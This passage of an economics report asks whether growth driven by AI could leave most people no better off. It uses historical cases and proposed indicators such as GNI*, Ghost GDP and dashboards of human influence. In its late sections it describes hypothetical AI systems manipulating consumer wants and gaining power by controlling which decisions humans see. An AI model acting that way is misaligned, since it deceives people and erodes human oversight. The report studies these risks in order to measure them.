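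O'Connor replies that happiness has risen or fallen for long periods in many countries, so people can't be resetting the scale completely. But a partial reset would still hide part of the gain. It is also hard to tell a reset from adaptation, because the woman gives the same answer in both cases. If she has become used to her better life and enjoys it no more than the old one, growth has done little for her. If she enjoys it more but has raised her idea of a 7, growth has made her better off, but the survey doesn't show it.

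Asking people about their finances just before asking about their lives lowers the life satisfaction they report. The image of a ladder in Gallup's question makes people think of wealth and power, which could strengthen the link between their answers and their income.

Measures of daily feelings avoid some of these problems, but researchers have disagreed about how those feelings relate to income. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' daily happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth, who used phone prompts to ask people how they felt at that moment, found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. Their 2023 paper, *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, reported that happiness keeps rising with the logarithm of income for most people. It levels off at around $100,000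 only among the unhappiest 15 to 20 percent, and rises faster beyond that point among the happiest 30 percent. The study compares people with different incomes, so it can't show what happens when a whole country gets richer.

### Surveys as a warning of decoupling

Life satisfaction would be a poor test of whether growth had stopped benefiting people. If AI doubled GDP over 20 years and most people gained nothing, a β of 0.3 implies that their happiness would end up 0.2 points lower than if they had shared in the growth. Ordinary changes in a country's happiness could easily hide a gap of that size. In the 23 developed countries in the table above, satisfaction rose by only about 0.06 points in 31 years while GDP per person roughly doubled. Treating flat satisfaction as proof that growth had stopped benefiting people would therefore imply that this happened in rich countries decades before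 AI.

Surveys detect harm more easily than gains. People feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and the short-run link between happiness and GDP comes mainly from downturns. Unemployment would probably give the clearest signal. Suppose AI puts another 10 percent of adults out of work, and the government replaces all the income they lose. If each of them loses 0.45 points of life satisfaction and nobody else is affected, the national average falls by only 0.045, which is too little for a survey of 1,000 people to detect. But when Oparina and colleagues compare countries, average life satisfaction is 0.47 points lower where unemployment is 10 percentage points higher, or 0.23 points lower after adjusting for social conditions. These differences may be larger than 0.045 partly because unemployment also frightens people who still have jobs, though countries with high unemployment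 have other problems too. A fall of 0.47 would be clear in the next annual survey.

The World Happiness Report, the best-known publication of Gallup's results, ranks countries by three-year averages, so when a country's life satisfaction falls suddenly, its published score initially drops by only a third as much. Researchers who want a quick warning need the yearly figures.

A fall in life satisfaction would not show what caused it. The American average on Gallup's ladder dropped by about 0.04 points a year between 2006 and 2019, or roughly half a point in total, while GDP per person grew by 1 percent a year. Generative AI did not cause that decline. To link a change to AI, researchers have to compare people who are more and less exposed to it. Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella did this for German workers in *Artificial Intelligence and the Wellbeing of Workers*, published in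 2025. They found no sizeable harm to well-being or mental health among people in occupations more exposed to AI, but a small negative effect on life and job satisfaction when they measured exposure by workers' own reports. Their data end in 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

National averages could also hide the people who lose most. If most people's incomes fell together, their reported satisfaction might fall less because they compare themselves with others, even as they struggled to pay for food or rent. Life satisfaction questions also do not show whether people are losing influence over the economy, since someone living comfortably on public benefits may report a 7. Statistical offices could learn more from these surveys by interviewing the same people every year, asking them to rate their past as well as their present, and publishing the results by income and occupation.

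## Economies where GDP and living standards parted

Several economies have grown much faster than the living standards of most of their people. In Ireland, much of the extra output had little to do with the country's residents. In Equatorial Guinea, the output was real, but few people received the income from it. Industrial Britain, the Soviet Union and China invested much of their output in new capital, and economists still argue about what workers gave up for it.

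### Ireland's imported patents

Irish GDP grew by 26 percent in 2015, a figure the American economist Paul Krugman called "leprechaun economics". Multinationals had moved about €300 billion of assets to Ireland, mostly intellectual property, during a global clampdown on tax avoidance, according to The Irish Times' *CSO to remove 'leprechaun' from economic statistics*.

Ireland's GDP rose because national accountants credit production to whoever owns the patent. Suppose an American drug company moves a patent to its Irish subsidiary. A contractor in another country makes the pills, but the subsidiary owns and sells them, so the sales count as Irish exports and the contractor's fee as an import. The subsidiary's value added, say €100 a year, counts toward Ireland's GDP.

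| Euros | GDP | GNI | GNI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of Irish staff | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Irish tax on profits | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Depreciation of the patent | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Profit for the American owner | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 15 |

Gross national income (GNI), the modern version of GNP, excludes the American owner's profit but includes the depreciation, although the owner bears that loss too. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, therefore created modified GNI, or GNI*, which counts only the €15 that Ireland gets.

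GNI* = GNI − depreciation of imported research and intellectual property − depreciation of leased aircraft − income of redomiciled companies

Leasing companies based in Ireland own aircraft, many of which airlines fly outside the country. Redomiciled companies have moved their headquarters to Ireland, so their retained profits count in Irish GNI, according to *Demystifying Ireland's national income* (2023).

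According to the CSO's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*, GDP was €602 billion in 2025 and GNI was €430 billion. The three deductions, of €69 billion, €10 billion and €16 billion, left a GNI\* of €334 billion, or 55 percent of GDP. The ratio was 76 percent in 2014 and 62 percent in 2015, according to earlier CSO figures. Before adjusting for inflation, GDP rose by 35 percent between those two years and GNI\* by 9 percent.

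Modified domestic demand is a spending measure that adds up household consumption, government consumption and investment, but leaves out investment in leased aircraft and imported intellectual property. It also leaves out exports, so it doesn't count exported pills.

| Growth after inflation, percent | 2017–2025 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 65 | 8.0 |
| Net national income | 48 | 6.2 |
| GNI* | 41 | 4.7 |
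| Modified domestic demand | 35 | 4.7 |

Personal spending in Ireland grew by 2.6 percent in 2025, according to the CSO (2026), while industries dominated by multinationals grew by 14.5 percent. GDP can also make the domestic economy look weaker than it is. In the first quarter of 2026, GDP was 13 percent lower than a year earlier, yet modified domestic demand rose slightly over the quarter, according to AJ Bell's *Irish first-quarter economic slide less harsh than estimated* (2026).

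Only Ireland publishes GNI*, so the CSO (2023) recommends net national income for comparisons with other countries. Net national income subtracts all depreciation but still includes redomiciled companies' profits. These profits rose by €4.5 billion in 2025, which would explain most of the difference between growth in net national income and growth in GNI*.

Actual individual consumption is a better comparison for this report's question. It covers everything people consume, including health care and schooling paid for by the government or a charity, and adjusts for price differences between countries. In 2024, Irish GDP per head was 121 percent above the European Union average, but actual individual consumption per head was equal to the average, according to Eurostat's *GDP per capita, consumption per capita and price level indices* (2025). In 2025, Irish GDP per head was 138 percent above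 average, according to *Actual individual consumption per capita in the EU* (2026) by NSI, Bulgaria's statistics office.

Multinationals explain most of that gap. GNI* was 57 percent of GDP in 2024, so Irish income per head on that measure was very roughly 26 percent above the EU's average GDP per head. Saving, investment and high consumer prices could account for the rest. Irish people gained some jobs and tax revenue from the multinationals, though far less than GDP implies, so the gap doesn't mean that growth made them worse off.

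### Oil wealth in Equatorial Guinea

Equatorial Guinea, a small country in central Africa, had a GDP per head of $387 in 1989, in 2010 dollars, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Equatorial Guinea*. Large offshore oil discoveries in the 1990s lifted it into the upper-middle-income group. Income per head peaked in 2008 and has since more than halved. allAfrica, citing the World Bank, reports that the country was in recession for six years from 2015 and entered another recession in 2023.

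Oil money paid for construction in Equatorial Guinea, where produced capital, such as roads and buildings, increased 100-fold between 1995 and 2020 (World Bank, *Equatorial Guinea Economic Update*, 2025). But 24 percent of people still have no electricity and 32 percent have no piped water (World Bank, *Equatorial Guinea*). Life expectancy is 60.7 years, compared with 75 in countries with similar incomes (World Bank). Public spending on health, education and social protection is only about 2 percent of GDP, and fewer than one worker in five has a formal job (World Bank, *From Wealth to Inclusion*, 2025).

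Equatorial Guinea's consumption share would not have revealed how many of its people are poor. Bamwor's *Equatorial Guinea*, which copies figures from the CIA World Factbook, puts household consumption at 52.9 percent of GDP and GDP per head at $15,500 in 2024, adjusted for local prices. That implies average consumption of about $22 a day. Yet the World Bank estimated that 57 percent of people lived on less than $6.85 a day that year. The two figures use different base years for prices, but that can't explain a threefold gap. Either a small minority consumes most of the total or the national accounts overstate consumption.

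The boom's effect on poor people is harder to determine. Health and education improved, but the country ran no household survey between 2006 and 2022, and the World Bank warns that the poverty estimates from the two surveys aren't comparable.

An oil-rich country can have high living standards, as Norway does. Its GDP per head was 60 percent above the EU average in 2024, and its actual individual consumption per head was 21 percent above. Norwegians consume less than their GDP suggests, but more than people in any EU country except Luxembourg.

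### Engels' pause

In 1845, Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after him. By Allen's figures, British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, and real wages by 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and wages by 123 percent.

Allen argues that new technology first made capital scarce. The return on capital rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the mid-nineteenth. Property owners did most of the saving, so higher profits paid for more machines and buildings. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages began to rise with productivity. Other economists blame the earlier lag in wages on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive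 until 1846. Allen's model reproduces both phases without these factors, but they may still have had an effect.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes both the numbers and the conclusion. He calculates that Allen's own method should give 39 percent growth in output per worker, not 46. His larger objection concerns which prices to use:

labour's share = (wage / price of output) / output per worker

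Suppose a weaver's wage and the price of bread stay the same while new looms double the cloth he makes and halve its price. His output has doubled, but he can't buy more bread. The mill hasn't gained at his expense, since it sells twice as much cloth for the same money. Cloth buyers gain, and many buyers of British cloth lived abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of Britain's exports relative to its imports fell by 44 percent.

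| Growth in Britain, 1780–1840, percent | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 46 | 38 |
| Wages, adjusted for the prices of what workers bought | 12 | 21 |
| Wages, adjusted for the prices of what they produced | – | 44 |

Labour's share of national income was about 56 percent in 1800. Using output prices, Crafts finds that it rose to 59 percent by 1840. Putting his wage series adjusted for consumer prices into the same formula gives a fall to 51 percent. Profits rose from 17 percent of income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but on his figures almost all of that increase came from landowners' share.

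Crafts has the better argument about shares, since the formula requires output prices. The two are closer on living standards than they look. Even by Crafts's account, output per worker rose by 44 percent between 1770 and 1840, while the buying power of wages rose by 27 percent. Two other wage series show growth of 35 and 47 percent between 1780 and 1840, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them. He also points out that the population was growing more than twice as fast as the earlier economy could have supported without wages falling.

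Averages don't show how badly some workers fared. Handloom weavers' earnings fell from 276 pence a week in 1805 to 75 pence in 1830, and the power loom had eliminated most of their jobs by 1850.

Wages also leave out working hours and health. *Industrialization, health and human welfare* (Gallardo Albarrán, 2022) combines wages, life expectancy, working time and inequality in one measure for England, much as Jones and Klenow did for modern countries. The working year grew from roughly 2,500 to 3,200 hours, so some of the extra earnings came from longer hours. Life expectancy rose by five years before 1800 and then stagnated. Measured this way, welfare fell by about 0.3 percent a year between 1760 and 1800, even though GDP per head rose slightly, and then grew by 0.7 percent a year until 1850.

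Average height can be used to check living standards without a price index, because children who eat badly or are often ill grow less. Floud (2011), in *Nutritional status and physical growth in Britain, 1750–1980*, finds that average height rose for men born between the mid-eighteenth century and the late 1820s, then fell for those born from the 1830s to the early 1850s. Cinnirella (2008), in *Optimists or pessimists*, finds that nutrition worsened from 1740 to 1865, except for a partial recovery among people born between 1805 and 1814.

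The height data don't show whether life was getting worse before 1830, because much of the evidence comes from military recruits, and the kind of men who enlisted changed with the wages they could earn elsewhere. But both studies find that heights declined after 1830, when Crafts estimates that real wages were growing by 1 percent a year. Someone looking only at wages would have concluded that the pause was over while children were still getting shorter. Crowded, unhealthy cities are a likely reason for the decline.

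### Consumption postponed and consumption lost

Starting in 1928, Stalin's first five-year plans moved resources from consumption into heavy industry. China also invested a very large share of its output in the 2000s, though most of its people were already much better off than Soviet citizens had been. If household consumption falls from a share s<sub>0</sub> of output to s<sub>1</sub>, output has to grow by s<sub>0</sub>/s<sub>1</sub> − 1 for consumption to return to its original level.

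| | Soviet Union, 1928–1937 | China, 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption share at the start | 80% | 47% |
| Household consumption share at the end | 53% | 35% |
| Growth in output needed to break even | 51% | 34% |
| Approximate growth in output per head | 50% | 155% |
| Implied growth in consumption per head | About zero | About 90% |

The Soviet shares come from the American economist Abram Bergson, who reconstructed the country's accounts after the Second World War, and the Chinese figures come from official statistics. The consumption share fell steeply in both countries, but only China's output grew fast enough to make up for the fall within the decade.

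Robert Allen takes a more favourable view of the Soviet case too. In his 2003 book *Farm to Factory*, he calculates that consumption per head rose by about a fifth over roughly the same years. His figure is higher partly because he weights prices differently. He argues that the country could produce more consumer goods later because it built steel mills and machine factories first. Neither estimate accounts for the lives lost in the famine of 1932 and 1933, which killed at least five million people after the state took grain from the villages to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery.

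Some of the postponed consumption arrived in the 1950s and 1960s, when Soviet living standards rose considerably, but people who gave up consumption in 1930 and died before the 1950s never received it. A study that the US Congress published in 1981 still put consumption per head at about a third of the American level, and men's life expectancy had been falling since the mid-1960s. By then, much investment was going into old factories and remote Siberian oil and gas, and growth was slowing.

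Household consumption in China has recovered only partly as a share of GDP, to around 40 percent. The economist Michael Pettis argues that households paid for the boom through low interest on their savings and wages that lagged behind productivity, and that much of the later investment went into property and infrastructure worth less than it cost. The Shanghai economists Zhang Jun and Zhu Tian reply that official statistics understate consumption by around 10 percent of GDP, largely because they undervalue owner-occupied housing.

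Whether households lost out depends on how fast China would have grown with less investment. If their consumption had stayed at 47 percent of output, they could have consumed as much in 2010 with GDP per head growing by about 6.7 percent a year, instead of the actual rate of nearly 10 percent. Some of the return on the investment is still to come, because much of what China built has yet to wear out, but flats that nobody wants to live in will never provide any.

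### How the gaps ended, and the comparison with AI

| Case | How long the gap lasted | What narrowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Since 2015, and it has widened | Nothing yet |
| Equatorial Guinea | About 30 years so far | Mainly the fall in income |
| Britain | About 60 years on Allen's figures | More capital, which raised demand for workers |
| Soviet Union | A decade or more for consumption per head | Postwar growth, which later faded |
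| China | Consumption share fell for about a decade | Higher wages as spare rural labour ran short |

Economists found all of these gaps by looking beyond GDP to figures about people, including what they consumed, how long they lived and how tall they grew. Some of those figures took decades to assemble.

Ireland is a close precedent for how AI could distort the accounts. A trained model is intellectual property that loses value quickly, and a company can move it to another country on paper. That country's GDP would jump, but most of the increase would be depreciation and foreign profit. GNI* would correct for this, but most countries don't publish anything like it.

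AI could also bring back the British weaver's problem. If it makes software and advice very cheap but not food or housing, people who sell software and advice could produce far more without being able to buy much more. Crafts warns against using the industrial revolution as a precedent for a sudden shock from labour-saving technology. Steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, so British workers never faced a change as rapid as the one some researchers expect from AI.

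The comparison between these economies and one run largely by AI is weakest on how the gap between GDP and living standards closes. British mill owners and Chinese manufacturers needed more workers as they expanded, and eventually had to pay them more. If AI can do the work, more capital need not raise wages. Equatorial Guinea would then be the closer parallel, because its oil brings in a lot of money with few workers and its government doesn't depend on taxing wages. Norway's oil industry also needs few workers, but the state takes much of the income and saves it in a public fund that helps pay for health care, schools and pensions.

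## Indicators of an economy turning away from human needs

Economists worked out how British workers had fared during Engels' pause only generations later. Researchers who worry about AI want indicators that would give warning early enough for governments to act. Several proposals exist, but most of the economic ones would also react to an ordinary investment boom.

### Proposals for tracking human influence

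Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Other indicators they suggest are the share of popular cultural content that AI creates and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. The website *Tracking AI Influence* is intended to collect such indicators.

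Figures on AI use are hard to interpret. If AI writes all of a company's code, the programmers may have lost control of the product, or they may just be getting more done. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises this problem and suggests interviewing the people who use the AI.

Mao (2025), in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, starts from the question of why firms don't simply invest and sell to one another when consumers stop buying. Mao's answer is that investment stops when it no longer earns a return, and so far it has needed people to keep earning one. Cars, for example, raised productivity in other industries mainly by letting people move around. If AI could innovate and spread the gains itself, firms might no longer need people as workers or as customers. Mao lists three warning signs:

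- high unemployment and low inflation despite strong GDP growth
- a falling consumption share
- rising profits from sales to other businesses and lower spending on staff

Rising unemployment during rapid growth is the most distinctive indicator, because unemployment normally falls when an economy grows quickly, a pattern economists call Okun's law. The other two indicators are less distinctive. Consumption's share of output also falls in many investment booms, and sales between businesses can rise just because firms outsource more.

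Other proposals stay closer to the existing accounts. Columbia Business School wants reports on GDP to lead with the breakdown of growth into consumption, investment, government spending and trade, which BEA already publishes, and to pair GDP with real consumption per person and real wage growth. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking the share of income that goes to AI capital and how fast the cost of renting that capital changes, but warns that cloud computing makes both hard to measure.

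### Stanford's dashboards

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) publishes the most developed set of indicators on a free public platform it launched in June. One of the platform's dashboards, the Transformation Tracker, follows 12 American data series for signs of explosive growth driven by AI.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of the six tests that William Nordhaus, who helped create the "measure of economic welfare", proposed in 2021, when he concluded that an economic singularity was not near. The paper drops two tests because economists have no timely estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, or of productivity gains that the accounts miss. It drops the ratio of capital to output because that ratio could move either way, since firms might accumulate machines before those machines raise output much.

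| Evidence of transformation, July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity; energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

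The Stanford researchers see no decisive evidence of transformation. To rate a series, they fit a trend to the data up to 2019 and simulate the values expected if the series had stayed around its 2010 level. A reading in the top 5 percent of those simulations counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15 percent counts as mild evidence.

If the 12 series were unrelated, about two or three would be in the top fifth by chance, and six were there in July. But the series are related, and some were already rising before generative AI. The researchers deliberately count an old trend that continues as evidence, and both "strong" indicators are continuing long upward trends, so those two ratings are little evidence of what AI has changed.

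The supply-chain measures come closest to detecting machines that make machines. Suppose a computer sells for $100. The manufacturer pays $20 in wages, spends $50 on chips and keeps $30 as income from capital. The chip maker buys no inputs, pays $15 in wages and keeps $35. Capital's share along the whole chain is 65 percent ($30 plus $35). At 100 percent, machines would be making the product with no paid labour at any stage. This share is flat or falling slightly for American electronics.

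None of the 12 indicators measures household consumption or welfare. Most of them would rise whether AI made everyone much richer or enriched only a few people.

Another dashboard, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), uses payroll records from 25,000 firms to look for early harm to workers. In these records, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown by 1.1 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared, compared with 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0 percent in the least exposed.

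AI may not be the cause. Researchers in Denmark found a similar pattern by age, but it was no stronger in firms that encouraged their staff to use AI. The dashboard also follows a fixed group of firms, so it misses jobs that new companies create.

### Ghost GDP

In February 2026, James van Geelen of Citrini Research and the entrepreneur Alap Shah published an essay imagining an economic crisis in 2028 caused by AI. They described "Ghost GDP" as output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

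Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, turned the phrase into a formula. Chen describes Ghost GDP as the gap between the growth of real output and the growth of consumption-weighted income:

Ghost GDP = growth of output − growth of labour income

If output grows by 5 percent and labour income by 2 percent, Ghost GDP is 3 percentage points. Labour income is labour's share multiplied by output, so if both use the same prices, Ghost GDP is the rate at which labour's share is falling. On the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures given earlier, labour's share has fallen by an average of about 0.7 percent a year since 2000. Yet American households consume about as large a share of GDP as they did then, partly because they also receive benefits, interest and dividends.

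The formula doesn't match its description, because it leaves out capital income. Suppose people spend 85 cents of each dollar of labour income, as Chen assumes, and 35 cents of each dollar of capital income, the middle of the range Chen cites from earlier research.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour income | 56.0 | 57.1 | 2.0% |
| Capital income | 44.0 | 47.9 | 8.8% |
| Output | 100.0 | 105.0 | 5.0% |
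| Spending out of both incomes | 63.0 | 65.3 | 3.7% |

Weighting income by how much of it people spend reduces the gap from 3 points to 1.3.

Chen uses the idea in a stress test, not a forecast. In the model, firms replace workers, the workers spend less, and falling sales push other firms to automate too, unless new kinds of work appear fast enough. In 2,000 simulations with different assumptions, new work absorbed the displaced workers in the typical case, but about 14 percent of the simulations produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30 percent. That share depends on the ranges Chen chose for the assumptions, so it isn't the probability of a crisis. The model also assumes that people spend only 15 cents of each dollar of capital income, which makes a crisis more likely.

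In a rebuttal of the original essay, the trading firm Citadel Securities argues that AI lowers costs and therefore prices, so people can buy more with the same pay. It also argues that the extra profits are spent, invested or taxed (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

Chen accepts that falling prices could raise real consumption even if wages stall. A family earning $60,000 might spend $20,000 on its mortgage, $20,000 on food, fuel and health care, and $20,000 on things that AI can make more cheaply. If the price of those things halves, the family can buy everything it bought before and have $10,000 left over. The gain is smaller if firms keep part of the saving as profit, or if those things make up less of the family's budget. The mortgage payment doesn't fall with prices, so a pay cut of more than $10,000 would leave the family worse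 off.

Citadel Securities adds that output can't rise while total demand collapses, because if GDP grows, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must be growing too. This is a good objection to the essay's idea of output that nobody buys, but it doesn't address Mao's worry that investment will grow in place of consumption. According to Lichtenberg, Robert Allen, who named Engels' pause, thinks Britain and the United States have been in another one since the early 1970s.

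### Ten years of growth at 20 percent

Suppose households consume 68 percent of GDP, as in the United States. For ten years, GDP grows by 20 percent a year and household consumption by 3 percent, both after inflation, while the population stays the same.

| | Start | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 144 | 249 | 619 |
| Household consumption | 68 | 72 | 79 | 91 |
| Everything else | 32 | 72 | 170 | 528 |
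| Consumption share | 68% | 50% | 32% | 15% |

The consumption share falls by more than three-quarters, yet people consume 34 percent more on average. Looking at only the share or only the level would lead to opposite conclusions about how people fared over the decade.

Neither figure shows who got the extra consumption. Chen's central estimate is that the richest fifth of Americans by income account for 59 percent of consumer spending. If they start with that share here, the same totals could hide very different outcomes:

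| Change in consumption over ten years | Richest fifth | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains equally | +34% | +34% |
| The richest fifth gets the whole gain | +58% | 0% |
| Everyone else loses a tenth | +65% | −10% |

Only the last two rows are decoupling, although the human share of output falls equally in all three.

The makeup of output other than household consumption also matters. If much of it is public health care and schooling, household consumption understates the benefit to people, but if it is data centres used to build more data centres, people may gain nothing from it.

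Price changes could also hide the shift. The scenario values everything at the first year's prices. If everything other than household consumption became 90 percent cheaper relative to consumer goods, household consumption would still be 63 percent of GDP at current prices. Official growth would be well below 20 percent, because statisticians keep updating the prices they use as weights. According to the deflator used in "AI GDP", the price of AI services fell by more than 90 percent in a single year.

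### Telling decoupling apart from other causes

The table compares harmful decoupling with three other developments that could be mistaken for it. The entries are the likely effects of each if nothing else changes. For profit shifting, they are the effects in a country that receives the profits, such as Ireland.

| Indicator | Harmful decoupling | Ordinary investment boom | Profit shifting | Ageing population |
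|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Fast | Fast | Sudden jump | Slow |
| Consumption share | Falls for many years | Falls, then recovers | Falls suddenly | Steady or rises |
| Real consumption of the poorer four-fifths | Flat or falling | May pause, then rises | Little change | Grows slowly |
| Labour's share of income | Falls | Little lasting change | Falls suddenly | Could go either way |
| Household disposable income as a share of GDP | Falls | May dip, then recovers | Falls suddenly | Steady, through pensions |
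| Employment among people aged 25 to 54 | Probably falls | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| GNI* compared with GDP | Keeps pace | Keeps pace | Falls far behind | Keeps pace |
| **Combination that separates the case** | **GNI\* grows for years while most people's consumption doesn't** | **Employment rises, and consumption later catches up** | **GDP jumps, but GNI\* and consumption don't** | **GDP growth slows while employment at ages 25 to 54 holds steady** |

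The consumption share can't distinguish between the first three cases, since it falls in all of them. GNI\*, which removes most of the profits that only pass through a country, quickly identifies profit shifting. An ageing population can hold down consumption per person without anyone's pay falling. If 55 people in every 100 work instead of 60, and each produces as much as before, output per person drops by 8 percent. Ageing also slows GDP growth, which distinguishes it from decoupling.

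Decoupling and an investment boom are the hardest to tell apart, because the decisive evidence is whether most people's consumption eventually rises, and that comes late. Employment gives the earliest evidence, but it is imperfect because AI could hold down wages without destroying jobs, and people who lose their jobs could still consume more if the government sends them money. Measuring net rather than gross product would also help, because it excludes investment that only replaces worn-out chips.

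These cases can occur together. A country with an ageing population could receive an AI company's patents during an investment boom, and statisticians would have to estimate each effect separately.

### Late figures and fixed thresholds

The most useful indicator in the table is also among the slowest to be published. BEA's latest income distribution figures are for 2024. In the ten-year scenario, with a two-year delay, statisticians would be publishing a consumption share of 68 percent when the true share was already 50 percent.

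Productivity figures and unemployment claims can mislead when hiring slows. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that slower hiring is inflating American productivity growth. If a firm doesn't replace staff who leave, its hours might fall by 5 percent and its output by 2 percent. Output per hour then rises by about 3 percent, although the firm is producing less. Unemployment claims can also miss the slowdown in hiring, because nobody files a claim for a job that a firm never created. Chen calls this an "observation gap".

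Setting thresholds in advance stops people from explaining away bad news. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the thresholds for human influence should lie, and the scenario shows how hard they are to choose. A warning triggered when the consumption share dropped below 60 percent would come in the first year, even if everyone was gaining. Average consumption would never fall, so a warning based on a fall would not be triggered even if four-fifths of people were losing.

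Chen goes further than most by listing 11 warning signs and stating what result would count against each. For example, the prediction about wages fails if pay grows faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others through 2028. Some of the signs are weak, such as a fall in the velocity of money (GDP divided by the money supply). Velocity fell by 36 percent between 1997 and 2025, but the consumption share did not fall, so a failure of money to reach consumers can't explain the decline.

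### Gaming and manipulation

An indicator becomes less reliable once governments or companies have a reason to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a government promises to raise consumption's share of GDP. If GDP is 100 and consumption is 68, the government could cancel power grid investment worth 5. GDP would drop to 95 and the share would rise from 68 to about 72 percent, but consumption would still be 68.

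Companies could change the figures by relabelling what they buy. If a firm pays $240 a year for an employee's AI subscription and the employee uses it for work, the subscription counts as an input. If the firm offers it as a perk for private use, it counts as pay in kind, and both household consumption and GDP rise by $240.

Measures of human control are even easier to game. A company that has to keep people in charge of decisions could hire someone to approve everything without reviewing it. The forum post on disempowerment suggests testing such reviewers by sending them decisions they ought to reject. A commenter points out that this won't catch every failure, since even when a reviewer spots a problem, the organisation may be slow to act, or reluctant to because of legal liability.

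Consumption can also rise because AI systems have changed what people want. Ruan warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. If an AI shopping assistant persuades a family to spend $50 a month from its savings on subscriptions it would not otherwise have wanted, the consumption share rises and the economy appears to serve people better. Researchers could check for this by asking people whether they would make the same purchases again, or by paying some of them to go without the assistant for a month and seeing what they buy.

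### Influence over decisions

Household consumption would not reveal that people were losing their say in how society works, because it could rise every year while this happened. In the ten-year scenario, a government that collected most of its taxes from data centres would have less reason to listen to voters, even if it paid them generous benefits.

Moon and Boudreaux's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (RAND, 2026) notes that there are no widely accepted measures of the loss of human agency. It proposes looking at which groups have enough power to settle a decision, how small such a group can be, and who belongs to it.

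On a five-person committee that approves loans by majority vote, any three members can decide. If AI systems take over two seats, the three remaining people can still outvote them, but only if all three agree. If AI systems take a third seat, they can decide without any human vote. Approval takes three votes throughout, so the change is visible only in the make-up of the winning groups.

AI systems could also gain influence without any votes, by choosing which applications the committee sees. Moon and Boudreaux therefore count control of the agenda as a separate way for people to lose power. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, addresses the related problem of how to measure different groups' power to shape AI.

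Moon and Boudreaux want governments and companies to track who makes their decisions over many years, because each step may not look alarming on its own. They also recommend testing whether an organisation could go back to human decision-making, which would require keeping people who still know how to do the work.
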